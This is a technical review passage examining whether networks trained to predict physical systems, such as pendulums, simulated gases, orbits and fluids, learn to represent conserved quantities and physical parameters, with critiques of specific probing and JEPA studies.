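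The pendulum's limited range of motion may explain why a Hamiltonian network's energy error stays bounded. The network exactly conserves its own Ĥ, apart from numerical error. Gruver and colleagues warn that Ĥ can differ greatly from the true energy even if its slopes are accurate, since small differences add up over distance. But if the slopes are off by at most δ throughout a region, the gap between Ĥ and the energy can change between two states in that region by at most δ times the distance between them. A swinging pendulum stays in a small region, so its energy error remains bounded no matter how long it swings. For a plain network, the limit on energy error grows with time. In the more complicated systems that Gruver and colleagues studied, energy errors grew steadily in both kinds of network, perhaps because the predicted trajectories left the region that the training data covered.

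### Internal energy in networks that simulate gases

Linear probes can recover a form of energy from some next-state networks. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) probed networks trained to predict the next state of simulated gases for total internal energy, which is the gas's thermal energy summed over the whole volume. On simulations with settings outside the training range, the probe's estimates from the best network had a correlation with the true values of 0.83 for a turbulent layer of cooling gas and 0.91 for the outer envelope of a red supergiant star. A linear regression on the raw inputs reached only 0.32 and 0.25.

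Total internal energy is a poor test of the sufficiency argument, although this result looks like a counterexample. The networks receive the pressure P at every grid point, and in the turbulent layer the internal energy per unit volume is P/(γ − 1) with γ = 5/3, or exactly 1.5P. The total is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs and, unlike a pendulum's energy, requires no squares or products.

The raw inputs probably scored low because of how Internò and colleagues set up the comparison. For the turbulent layer, the regression on the inputs had to fit 65,536 weights, one for each of four variables at each of 128 × 128 points, from a small number of simulations. The probe on the activations used the same few weights at every point and added up the results. Applied to the raw inputs, that simpler probe would need only a weight of 1.5 on pressure to give the current internal energy exactly.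 The actual target was the energy one step later, which presumably differs little. With the same probe on both, the inputs might therefore have scored higher than the activations.

Next-state training also directly encourages these networks to represent internal energy, because pressure is one of their outputs and the next internal energy is a weighted sum of those outputs. Liao and Cao would call it output-entangled, like the momentum of two bodies on a spring. Internal energy is also not conserved in the turbulent layer, where the equations include a cooling term that removes energy at a rate of E/t_cool, with t_cool being the cooling time. An accurate network has to predict this loss.

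Internò and colleagues support their experiments with a bound on a linear probe's error, which in simplified form is

probe error ≤ C₁ · (prediction error) + C₂ · (curvature² × variance of the state) + a small term for the time step

Curvature measures how far a quantity departs from a weighted sum of the state variables, so the bound is most useful for quantities with zero curvature, like the internal energy of an ideal gas. But the bound applies to the change in a quantity from one step to the next. For a conserved quantity that change is always zero, so a probe with all its weights set to zero predicts it perfectly. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect a conserved quantity to be decodable.

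Their results also don't support a simple link between accurate prediction and decodable energy. For the supergiant, two networks based on Fourier transforms had prediction errors of 0.05 and 0.04, lower than the 0.09 of a standard U-Net. Yet probes for internal energy were off by 95% and 93% on average in the Fourier networks and by 26% in the U-Net. They also probed different layers in the two architectures.

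The supergiant results hint at one quantity that is not a weighted sum of the inputs. Internò and colleagues searched for a simple formula that reproduced the probe's output and found 1.45P + 0.42ρv_r², where ρ is density and v_r is the velocity away from the star's centre. The second term is close to the kinetic energy of that motion, ½ρv_r². They interpret it as a valid correction because it has the units of energy per volume. But internal energy by definition excludes the energy of the gas's bulk motion, so the term could equally be an error that correlates with the right answer. Their search strongly favoured formulas with consistent units, which leaves few simple alternatives, and they had only three test settings. Probing for kinetic energy itself, in both the trained network and an untrained one, would test more directly whether next-state training had made a squared quantity decodable.

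## What changes when the network does not see the full state?

The sufficiency argument applies to networks that receive the full state, but many forecasting tasks don't provide it. A camera records a pendulum's angle but not its velocity, and a telescope records a planet's position but not its mass. The latest observation then doesn't determine the next one, but a conserved quantity can supply some of the missing information.

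Suppose a network receives only the current angle θ of a 1 m pendulum that is passing its lowest point. The pendulum passes this point at 0.55 radians per second if it swings with an amplitude of 10°, and at 4.43 radians per second if the amplitude is 90°. Given θ, the energy E therefore determines the next angle θ′ except for the direction of motion, so the conditional mutual information I(θ′; E | θ) is greater than zero.

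A second angle removes most of this advantage, because two successive angles give the velocity, and angle and velocity together determine everything else, including the energy. Hiding the velocity forces a network to combine observations from different times, but it doesn't require the network to represent energy.

A hidden constant has a stronger effect. Let the pendulums differ in length L, which the network doesn't receive. For short steps, three successive angles satisfy

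θₜ₊₁ − 2θₜ + θₜ₋₁ ≈ −(g/L) Δt² sin θₜ

The network needs g/L to predict the next angle accurately, and it can compute g/L from any three earlier angles. If we count L as part of the state, g/L is a conserved quantity.

The network needs a longer history when measurements are noisy. With L = 1 m, θ = 30° and a step of 0.02 s, the right-hand side is about 0.002. If each angle has an error of 0.001, the left-hand side has an error of 0.0024, which is larger than the quantity itself. The network can reduce this error only by combining many observations, which works well for constants because every observation concerns the same value. Energy is useful for the same reason when noise obscures the velocity.

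### Belief states

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied an exact version of this summary of the past. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov processes, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol with each move. The belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. If T⁽ˣ⁾ lists the probabilities of emitting symbol x while moving from one state to another, and η is the current belief state written as a row, then the new belief state is

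η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

where 1 is a column of ones, so that the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

One of their examples is a process that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point and sees 01 can conclude that the random digit comes next. After 10, the random digit is equally likely to have been the 0, in which case another 0 comes next, or the 1, in which case another 1 comes next. The next digit is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1 after either sequence, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 after 01 and has only a 25% chance of being 0 after 10. A network that represented 01 and 10 the same way would predict the next digit just as well but later digits worse.

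A recurrent network has to keep this distinction because it can't return to earlier symbols. Shai and colleagues say that the theory's implications are much less obvious for transformers, which can. They tested a transformer on a process with three hidden states, whose possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear regression on the last layer's 64 activations reproduced the fractal, even for the 80% of inputs left out of the fit, and became more accurate as the transformer trained.

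A second process has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same next-symbol prediction. No single layer encoded them well, but all the layers together did. The distances between the encoded belief states matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-symbol predictions. The networks had therefore kept distinctions that they didn't need for predicting the next symbol. Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the networks use these distinctions, though Emneby and colleagues' edits suggest that a similar transformer does use them.

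A constant hidden parameter is a hidden state that never changes. The update then only multiplies the probability of each possible value by the probability of the latest symbol under that value, so the belief gradually narrows to the true value. Shai and colleagues expect transformers to represent these beliefs too, but they tested only processes that keep returning to all their hidden states.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

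Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received the positions of the star and its planets at intervals of either a week or six months, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 bins. The full state also includes velocities and constant masses, which the network would have to infer. On new solar systems, its predictions of the next position had an R² above 0.9999.

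Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics by training it further (fine-tuning it) to predict the gravitational force on a planet. They provided 1% of the true forces along orbits in our solar system, and the network's predictions were poor.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and ran a symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that reproduces the network's predictions. The true law is F = Gm₁m₂/r². For five samples of solar systems, the regression returned five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they repeated the procedure with a model that received the true state, the regression recovered the correct law every time.

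That comparison is uneven, because the second model received the masses. A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so it can be inferred only from the star's motion. A planet with a thousandth of its star's mass, orbiting at five times the Earth–Sun distance (5 AU), moves the star by about 0.005 AU, which is less than the 0.014 AU width of each bin. In such a system, no network could infer the strength of the force from the positions, however well it had learned the law of gravitation.

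The long time step also makes force less useful. Earth travels halfway around its orbit in six months, so its next position depends on the shape and period of the whole orbit, and only indirectly on the force at the starting point. A network could predict these sequences accurately by computing the ellipse.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the network relies on separate rules of thumb for different tasks. They found further evidence by taking a network trained on Othello moves and fine-tuning it to output the whole board. When the network got the board wrong, the legal next moves on that board were often still exactly the right ones. In tests of five architectures, the fine-tuned networks treated two boards more alike if the same moves were legal on both. This is in tension with the belief-state results, but it fits Rofin and colleagues' finding that discs irrelevant to the next move are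 harder to decode.

### Reading the force without retraining

Internò and colleagues, who also probed the gas simulations, argue that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size, but froze the network and fitted a linear probe for the force. They tested it on 50 sets of orbits with settings outside the training range:

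| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear regression on the raw inputs | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on frozen activations | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

Fine-tuning the whole network gave erratic results, with a reported spread of ±0.35. It changed the deeper layers so much that their CKA with the original layers fell below 0.2. Among the units whose weights changed most, the best correlations with speed and distance dropped by about 0.15, but the best correlation with mass did not drop. Internò and colleagues blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star has a mass of 1.0, whereas masses varied in the original training data.

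The comparison between probing and fine-tuning may partly reflect the data as well as the method. In their fluid experiments, Internò and colleagues fitted the probes on the varied data used for the original training. If they did the same here, the probe learned from many star masses, while fine-tuning used only one. Fitting a probe on the single-mass data too would show how much this difference matters. They also chose which layer to probe by its score on the same 50 test sets, and they don't report a score for an untrained network.

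The probe's output also matches only part of Newton's law. Symbolic regression on that output found a 1/r² term plus a remainder that depends on the distance and the star's mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by both masses. The frozen network thus seems to encode how the force changes with distance. Swapping activations along the force direction would test whether the network also uses this information to predict the next position.

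In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) ran a similar fine-tuning test, again on a network that received only positions, but also scored the direction of the force, which doesn't depend on the masses. After fine-tuning on 25 force labels per orbit, the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions averaged 0.337, where 1 is perfect and random directions average 0. Hidden masses can't explain this result, because the force points from the planet to the star and the network received both positions. Internò and colleagues' objection still applies, however, because Christou and colleagues retrained the whole network, and they tested only one pretrained network.

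### Two positions or a hundred

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for the missing force law. Vafa and colleagues' network starts with an unrelated random vector for every coordinate bin, so it has to learn which bins are close together. When Liu and colleagues probed these vectors after training, they recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. They consider this too inaccurate for computing distances and forces, though later layers could improve on it.

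They therefore trained new transformers on continuous coordinates to predict the next position, with squared error as the loss. In their data, the star stays at the origin and GM, the gravitational constant times the star's mass, is always 1. This leaves velocity as the only hidden variable. Each sequence has 100 positions, 0.2 time units apart. The semi-major axis a, half the ellipse's longer diameter, ranges from 0.5 to 2. The period, 2πa^(3/2), ranges from 2.2 to 17.8 time units, so every sequence covers at least one full orbit.

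Liu and colleagues varied the context length, the number of recent positions available for each prediction. They then probed for two groups of quantities:

- The force, which changes along the orbit. They probed for its strength and its two components.
- The shape of the ellipse, which is conserved. They probed for a, the semi-minor axis b and the two components of the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector A. This vector points towards the planet's closest approach to the star, and here its length is the orbit's eccentricity.

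The ellipse fixes the conserved quantities discussed earlier. Per unit mass, the energy is −1/(2a) and the size of the angular momentum is b/√a.

| Probe target | R² with 2 positions | R² with 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

These are the best scores from any layer. At intermediate context lengths, the averages shifted steadily from one pattern to the other. A caption in the appendix reverses this, with longer contexts favouring force and shorter ones favouring the ellipse. The caption is almost certainly a mistake, because it contradicts both the main text and the appendix's description of the same results.

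Liu and colleagues call the network given two positions Newtonian and the one given 100 Keplerian, after the astronomer who described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them by a force. The labels slightly overstate the difference, because a probe with an R² of 0.9 still recovers most of the variation in the other group of quantities. Without an untrained control, we also can't tell how much of that 0.9 comes from training. Still, the share of variance left unexplained changes between the two networks by a factor of about 100 for the force and 50 for the ellipse.

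### Why a longer history can favour conserved quantities

The longer history gives the network almost no information that it would otherwise lack. These orbits contain no noise, so two exact positions a short time apart nearly determine the velocity. Because GM never varies, they also nearly determine the ellipse. The ellipse's shape adds almost no information about the next position in either network, so redundancy can't explain why one network encodes the shape much more precisely.

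A longer history does make another computation available. With two positions, a network can predict the next one from the force F:

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + Δt² F(rₜ)

where r is the position vector and F is the force per unit mass, −r/|r|³. With more positions, it can fit the ellipse instead. Every point on an ellipse with the star at the origin satisfies

|r| + A·r = b²/a

For a known position, this equation is linear in b²/a and the two components of A. Three past positions are enough to solve for these three unknown constants. The network must then compute how far the planet moves along the ellipse in one step. On the shortest orbits, it might also copy the planet's motion from earlier passes, because 100 positions cover almost nine orbits.

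The first formula also shows that a high probe score for force need not mean that the network calculated its prediction from the force. Rearranging it gives

F(rₜ) ≈ (rₜ₊₁ − 2rₜ + rₜ₋₁)/Δt²

which is a weighted sum of the output and two inputs. A layer that holds both positions and an accurate prediction therefore makes the force linearly decodable, however the network arrived at the prediction. This can't explain the whole score of 0.999, because the approximation fails close to the star, where the force is greatest. On the most extreme orbit, the planet passes at a distance of 0.1 while moving at 4.2 per time unit, so in one step it travels several times that distance.

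Noise during training could also lead a network to encode the ellipse. In earlier experiments in the same paper, Liu and colleagues added random errors to the past positions but kept the target exact. Networks trained this way were more stable when they ran on their own predictions, and errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 worked best. Liu and colleagues don't report the noise level for the networks with different context lengths, but they attribute the 100-position network's better long-range predictions to greater robustness to noise.

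Noise of 0.1 in the positions would change the task considerably. A velocity computed from two such positions has an error of √2 × 0.1/0.2, or about 0.7, in each component, while a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 has a speed of 1. Two positions would leave the state quite uncertain, so averaging over the whole orbit to estimate its constants would improve the prediction. The probes must have run on nearly exact positions, because errors of 0.1 would make it impossible to recover the force with an R² of 0.999. We can't infer from this whether the networks also trained on exact positions.

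Training networks with both context lengths, with and without noise, would separate the two explanations. If the 100-position network still encoded the ellipse almost perfectly without noise, the availability of an easier computation would be the better explanation. If its score fell to that of the two-position network, the better explanation would be the need to average out errors.

Liu and colleagues trained networks to predict next positions in an orbit, and found that conserved quantities could be decoded less precisely from a network given two positions than from one given a long history. This bears on the argument about full states because the two-position network is close to a full-state predictor. The experiment also shows that training on next positions alone can produce a network that encodes an orbit's conserved quantities almost perfectly, without any labels for them. It doesn't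 show how targets affect representations, since only the input changed.

### Supplying the missing variables

Another way to test the role of hidden variables is to provide them. Christou and colleagues did so in an experiment on angular momentum. They trained one network only to predict positions and another to output angular momentum as well, through an additional output that they dropped when generating forecasts. Each network received 32 time steps and then predicted 128 more by itself. The table shows the mean squared position error in AU², averaged over five random starts:

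| Inputs | Positions only as target | Angular momentum added |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Positions, velocities and masses | 0.23 | 0.14 |

The additional target reduced the error in all five pairs of networks when positions were the only inputs. Once the networks also received velocities and masses, it reduced the error in only three of the five pairs, and the remaining difference was smaller than the variation between random starts. The extra inputs did not improve the network trained on angular momentum.

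A likely reason is that angular momentum depends on velocity and mass. Learning to output it may teach a network to infer these hidden variables, which the other network has to learn from the positions alone. If so, the target helps because of the information it contains, and it may not matter that the target is conserved. Christou and colleagues compared it with a similar target that isn't conserved. The average error with that target was much higher, at 2.02, but angular momentum gave the better result in only three of five pairs. The evidence that conservation itself helps is therefore weak.

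### A language model that continues trajectories

Networks can also infer hidden variables in systems they weren't specifically trained to predict. In *Uncovering Emergent Physics Representations Learned In-Context by Large Language Models*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Qwen3 a list of past measurements as text and had it continue the list without further training. The measurements came from simulations of three masses joined by springs and of three coupled pendulums. Each prompt contained only one variable, such as the position of the first mass, so the model never saw the full state. Its forecasts generally improved as the history grew from 64 to 1,024 time steps.

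Song and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into many features. The features that best matched the system's total, kinetic and potential energy correlated with them more strongly than with random numbers, especially in the middle layers. For the springs, the correlations also grew with the length of the history. Removing the 1% of features that correlated most with total energy made the forecasts worse.

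However, the spring forecasts do not require energy. Each variable is a sum of three oscillations with fixed frequencies, so its next value is a weighted sum of its previous six values. The weights depend on the masses and springs but not on the energy. The size of the oscillations does change with energy, and tracking that size should help a model continue a list of numbers.

It is hard to tell from the correlations whether a feature represents energy or the size of the oscillations. In a spring system, kinetic and potential energy each average half of the total over time, so a feature that tracks size will tend to correlate with all three energies. Total energy also has only one value per trajectory, so many features that differ between trajectories could match it by chance. The correlations with random numbers fell steadily as the history grew, as we would expect if each time step had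 its own random number. Assigning one random number to each trajectory would be a fairer comparison.

The removal experiment suggests that the model uses these features, but removing the same number of random features would show whether the damage is specific to them. To test whether the features encode energy, Song and colleagues could compare trajectories in which the variable in the prompt swings equally far but the total energy differs. A feature that encodes energy should activate differently on these trajectories, while one that encodes the size of the numbers should not.

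## Which objectives make a network learn conserved quantities and physical parameters?

Training a network to output energy makes energy easy to decode, as in Liao and Cao's wave network, but it requires energy values for training. Other objectives use only the fact that a conserved quantity stays constant, so they also work for systems whose conserved quantities nobody has identified.

### Asking whether two observations match

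In *Discovering Symmetry Invariants and Conserved Quantities by Interpreting Siamese Neural Networks*, Wetzel, Melko and colleagues (2020) trained a network to classify whether two observations of a particle orbiting a fixed centre came from the same trajectory. Each observation gave the particle's position (x, y) and velocity (v_x, v_y). They simulated 50,000 matching pairs and made 50,000 mismatched pairs by shuffling. The network classified about 97% of 10,000 new pairs correctly.

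The network reduces each observation s to a single number f(s), with the same weights for both observations, and then computes

probability of a mismatch = sigmoid(w(f(s) − f(s′))² + b)

where the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The output depends on the observations only through f, so there is no need for an intervention to establish that the network uses whatever f encodes. To judge the pairs well, f has to stay nearly constant along a trajectory and differ between trajectories.

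Wetzel and colleagues identified f by fitting it with polynomials in the four inputs. A weighted sum of the inputs explained none of its variance, but a polynomial of degree 2 explained 99%. Nearly all of that polynomial was −403(xv_y − yv_x), a multiple of the angular momentum. Energy is also conserved in this system, but f did not correlate with it. They then retrained the network on trajectories that all had the same angular momentum. The network reached about 99% accuracy, and f now correlated strongly with energy.

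The objective therefore required some conserved quantity, and the data affected which one the network computed. The network may have learned angular momentum first because its formula needs only two products, while the energy formula includes the reciprocal of the distance to the centre. In a similar task from special relativity, holding the only available invariant constant reduced test accuracy to 57%, so the network had no other way to match the pairs.

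*Discovering Physical Concepts with Neural Networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2020) describes SciNet, a network with an encoder that compresses observations into a few numbers and a decoder that receives these numbers along with a question. In one task, a free particle hits a particle attached to a rotating rod. The encoder receives both particles' motion before the collision. The question consists of the free particle's motion after the collision and a later time, and the decoder must predict where the other particle will be at that time.

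SciNet could store only one number for this task, and it learned to store the total angular momentum. That number is enough because subtracting the free particle's angular momentum after the collision leaves the rod's. A question about the free particle's original speed would have required SciNet to store a different number from the same observations.

### A loss that rewards constancy

Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Is Not Physics*, wrote the requirement for a conserved quantity directly into a loss. Their network f receives a state s and outputs one number. The loss has up to three terms:

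- **Constancy:** the average of (f(sₜ₊₁) − f(sₜ))² over consecutive states in a trajectory.
- **Variation:** λ_var · max(0, ε − Var f(s₀)), where the variance is taken across the trajectories' starting states. Without this penalty, a network could minimise the loss by giving the same output for every state. The penalty disappears once the variance reaches ε.
- **Alignment (optional):** λ_align times the average squared difference between f(s₀) and the true energy E(s₀), after rescaling both to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

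Rewarding a network only for an output that is constant along each trajectory and varies between trajectories can't single out energy, because any function of a conserved quantity is also conserved. Suppose the energies E in the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then E and (E − ½)² are both constant along every trajectory, and either satisfies the variation term when multiplied by a large enough number, but the two are uncorrelated. For a projectile, the network could also learn horizontal velocity, which is conserved too.

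Bukowski and colleagues tested the loss on a projectile, a pendulum and a mass on a spring. They used a general network and a structured one that adds a function of velocity to a function of position, as the energy does in all three systems. The table gives the squared correlation between f and the true energy:

| Model and training | Projectile | Pendulum | Spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, no alignment | 0.711 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |
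| General, with alignment | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| General, with alignment and 1% noise | 0.993 | 0.978 | 0.993 |
| Structured, with alignment | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Structured, with alignment and 1% noise | 0.987 | 0.986 | 0.987 |

They interpret the near-zero scores as a sign that the network found a conserved quantity other than energy. But f may not have been conserved at all. In their 0.005 s time step, the spring moves through only 0.016 radians of its cycle. If f were the spring's position, the constancy term would be about 0.00025 times the variance of f, almost as low as for a conserved quantity. Position is also uncorrelated with energy when the data cover both sides of equilibrium equally. Bao's measure, the variance within trajectories divided by the total variance, would distinguish the two cases, because it is zero for any function of energy but not for position.

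The network might have learned to compute energy from the alignment term alone, because every training trajectory came with an energy value and the starting states cover much of the range of motion. The high scores with alignment are therefore weak evidence that the constancy objective helps. Training with only the alignment term would show how much constancy adds.

Noise reversed the ranking of the two models on the projectile and the spring, but not on the pendulum. Bukowski and colleagues ran each condition only once and call this result preliminary. With noise, the two models differ by at most 0.008, so another random start could change the ranking.

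The results for a third model, a weighted sum of simple terms such as ω², θ² and cos θ, depended heavily on how it was trained. With alignment, the model scored 0.78 on the pendulum after 256 passes through 20,000 trajectories and 0.9998 after 512 passes through a million. The longer training gave the same score with 1% noise added. Both the amount of data and the number of passes increased, so we can't tell from this comparison which one mattered.

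Bukowski and colleagues attribute the score of 0.78 to a solution dominated by the kinetic term ω² that missed the cos θ term. But if the starting states evenly fill the reported ranges, kinetic energy accounts for only about 16% of the variance in total energy at the start, so the model must also have captured some of the potential energy, perhaps through θ². The exact formula was available to the model from the beginning, but the shorter training didn't find it.

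### How large is the energy drift?

*Prediction Is Not Physics* also examines whether accurate predictions conserve energy. Bukowski and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a prediction over many small steps, to generate the change from one state to the next. Its trajectories were accurate, with average squared errors between 0.0003 and 0.006. But the standard deviation of the energy within a trajectory was 7,500 times as large as in the true trajectories for the projectile, 23,000 times for the spring and 36,000 times for the pendulum.

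These ratios greatly exaggerate the drift. True energy is constant within each trajectory, so the standard deviation in the denominator is only the simulation's numerical error, which is less than a millionth for the pendulum. A more precise simulator would increase the ratio even if the diffusion model stayed the same. The pendulum's generated energy had a standard deviation of 0.023, which is about 0.7% of the standard deviation of energy across trajectories with evenly spread starting states (about 3.3).

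The drift occurred even though the researchers used the structured network's estimate of energy to nudge each generated state back towards its initial energy. Even with a squared correlation of 0.9999, that estimate has a typical error of 1% of the spread, or 0.033, so a correction based on it can't be expected to hold the true energy much steadier than 0.023. The results do show that low prediction error doesn't guarantee exact conservation, but the error in the energy estimate is enough to explain the size of the pendulum's drift.

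### Keeping an invariant because it helps

In *Noether Networks*, Alet, Doblar and colleagues (2021) judge a candidate invariant g by its effect on predictions, so they don't need energy values. Their method first predicts a trajectory and measures how much g changes along it. It then adjusts the predictor's weights by one gradient step to reduce that change, and predicts again. Training selects the g that makes the second prediction most accurate. A constant g gives a gradient of zero, which leaves the prediction unchanged, so the method needs no separate variation term.

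For the pendulum and the spring, Alet and colleagues searched for conserved quantities among formulas with consistent physical units. The pendulum's true invariant was p² − 3.00 cos q, where q is the angle and p the momentum, and the search found p² − 2.99 cos q. Enforcing conservation of this quantity reduced the prediction error from 0.0563 to 0.0423, almost exactly the same as with the true formula. For the spring, the method found q² + 1.002p² instead of q² + p², but the error fell only from 0.0174 to 0.0165. The method also recovered the energy formula from measurements of a real pendulum, which loses energy to friction.

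Energy can therefore be useful to a predictor trained on full states, as in Bao's experiment with video. But Alet and colleagues added the invariant as a separate function and gave the predictor a procedure for using it, so this doesn't mean that the predictor had already represented energy.

### Predicting an encoding instead of the data

Physical parameters such as a fluid's viscosity also stay constant along a trajectory. Researchers have used them to compare raw prediction with latent prediction, in which a network encodes the data it sees and predicts the encoding of data it doesn't see. The main family of such networks is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

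A JEPA can make prediction trivial by encoding every input identically, so it needs a safeguard against this collapse. *Representation Learning for Spatiotemporal Physical Systems* (Qu, Morel and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss with three terms. The first is the squared difference between the predicted and actual encodings of the next frames. The second penalises any dimension of the encoding whose standard deviation falls below 1, and the third penalises correlations between dimensions.

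The prediction and variance terms closely resemble Bukowski and colleagues' constancy and variation terms. An encoding of viscosity satisfies both, since viscosity stays the same within a simulation and differs between simulations. However, a JEPA also has a predictor, which can learn how the encoding changes over time. A spring's position and velocity together are just as predictable as its energy, so the loss is not inherently lower for quantities that stay constant.

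*How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (Littwin, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) compares raw and latent prediction mathematically in deep linear networks. It reports that latent prediction favours influential features, which are those with a high regression coefficient. For a single feature with value x in the visible part of the data and y in the hidden part, this coefficient, ρ, is the best number to multiply x by when predicting y. It equals λ/Var(x), where λ is the covariance of x and y.

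A small case shows where the preference comes from. Let the encoder have two layers and the predictor one, with a single weight w in each. If the weights start equal, they stay equal and follow

raw prediction: dw/dt = λw²(1 − w³/ρ)

latent prediction: dw/dt = λw⁴(1 − w/ρ)

Latent prediction starts more slowly because a weak encoder also produces weak targets, which adds a factor of w². The preference comes from the terms in brackets. At w = 0.05, they reduce the growth rate of a feature with ρ = 0.25 by 20% under latent prediction but only 0.05% under raw prediction.

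Now take two features that each contain a signal of variance 1, shared by the visible and hidden parts. Feature A contains nothing else, while feature B also has independent noise of variance 3 in each part. Both have λ = 1, but ρ is 1 for A and 0.25 for B. With starting weights of 0.01, the equations give:

| | A (clean) | B (noisy) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw prediction: time until w is half its final value | 98 | 97 |
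| Latent prediction: time until w is half its final value | 338,000 | 355,000 |
| Raw prediction: final standard deviation in the encoding | 1 | 0.79 |
| Latent prediction: final standard deviation in the encoding | 1 | 0.125 |

With raw prediction, the network learns features A and B at almost the same time. With latent prediction, it learns A first. The gap is only 5%, but the final rise is abrupt, so at time 345,000 the encoder represents A at full strength and B at only 2% of its eventual strength.

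B also remains more weakly represented after latent prediction than after raw prediction. If the activations have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a linear probe recovers B's visible value with an R² of 0.61 after latent prediction, compared with 0.98 after raw prediction.

When the hidden part of the data is the future, a constant that the network can measure exactly has ρ = 1, while unpredictable detail has a low ρ. The theory therefore suggests why latent prediction might favour physical parameters over noise. It doesn't explain how a network learns to compute energy, because a linear encoder can't square a velocity.

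Raw prediction also covers more than one objective. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) shows that in linear networks, plain reconstruction rewards total variance, whereas masked prediction, which predicts hidden inputs from visible ones, rewards correlations between inputs. Suppose two inputs each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, while a third, independent input has variance 3. If the network can keep only one feature, plain reconstruction keeps the third input, because the best combination of the other two has a variance of only 1.9. Masked prediction keeps what the first two share, because they don't help predict the third.

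*From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025) concludes that masked prediction selects features that recur across an image's patches. Viscosity affects a fluid's flow everywhere, so training a network to predict hidden pixels may lead it to encode viscosity.

### Recovering parameters from simulated fluids

Qu and colleagues tested four kinds of network on three simulated systems, each with two parameters to recover:

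- In active matter, rod-shaped particles drive the fluid around them. The parameters are the strength of this driving and the strength with which the particles align.
- In shear flow, layers of fluid slide past each other. The parameters are the Reynolds and Schmidt numbers, which compare viscosity with the fluid's inertia and with the rate at which matter diffuses.
- In Rayleigh–Bénard convection, a fluid is heated from below and cooled from above. The parameters are the Rayleigh and Prandtl numbers, which compare buoyancy with viscous forces and the diffusion of momentum with that of heat.

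VideoMAE, the raw-prediction counterpart to the JEPA, fills in hidden patches of a video. MPP predicts the next frame. DISCO uses a short history to infer a rule for how the system evolves, then applies that rule to move the system forward. For all but MPP, Qu and colleagues froze the network and trained an attentive probe, which learns how much weight to give each part of the encoding. The table shows the mean squared error, averaged over each system's two parameters:

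| Network | Active matter | Shear flow | Convection |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA | 0.079 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| VideoMAE | 0.160 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| DISCO | 0.057 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| MPP, whole network retrained | 0.230 | 0.59 | 0.08 |

The JEPA had a lower error than VideoMAE on every system. On shear flow, its error was lower with 10% of the labelled examples (0.57) than VideoMAE's was with all of them (0.67). Qu and colleagues conclude that latent prediction produces more physically informative representations than pixel prediction.

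DISCO, which did best on all three systems, complicates this conclusion. The researchers classify it as a latent-prediction model, but the rule it infers advances the physical fields, so its target is closer to MPP's than to the JEPA's. Its design may matter more than its target. The probe read the 384 numbers that specify the inferred rule. The current state enters separately, so these numbers mainly need to describe how one simulation's dynamics differ from another's, and within each system that difference is due to the parameters. As with Hamiltonian networks, the architecture can determine what a network computes even when the target is the raw state.

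The comparison between the JEPA and VideoMAE doesn't isolate the effect of the training target either. The JEPA is a convolutional network that predicts later frames. VideoMAE is a transformer that fills in patches hidden at the same places in every frame, so it can do its task without predicting the future. The JEPA's encoding has 128 numbers at each position and VideoMAE's has 384. Both trained for six passes through the data, but they may have used different amounts of computation, and one architecture may need more training than the other.

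The JEPA also differs from VideoMAE in its safeguard against collapse. Qu and colleagues chose the weights of the JEPA's three loss terms because they worked well in practice. *LeJEPA (2025)* describes such safeguards as sensitive to the data, the architecture and the training settings. The advantage over VideoMAE could therefore depend on this particular safeguard as well as on predicting encodings. MPP is even harder to compare, because it had not seen these three systems in pretraining and the researchers retrained all its weights.

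### Better parameter readings without better forecasts

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PDE-JEPA*, made a somewhat closer comparison. Their JEPA and their VideoMAE are both transformers that predict hidden parts of a simulation, one as encodings and the other as pixels. They also tested LNS, a convolutional network that compresses and reconstructs the fluid's state. They probed all three for viscosity in a simulated two-dimensional flow:

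| Probe and data | JEPA | LNS | VideoMAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive probe, 1,200 labelled trajectories: error | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| Attentive probe, 12,000 labelled trajectories: error | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| Attentive probe, 12,000 labelled trajectories: R² | 0.990 | 0.977 | 0.979 |
| Linear probe, new trajectories: R² | 0.966 | 0.142 | 0.919 |
| Linear probe, viscosities far outside the training range: R² | −11.3 | −23.4 | −15.9 |

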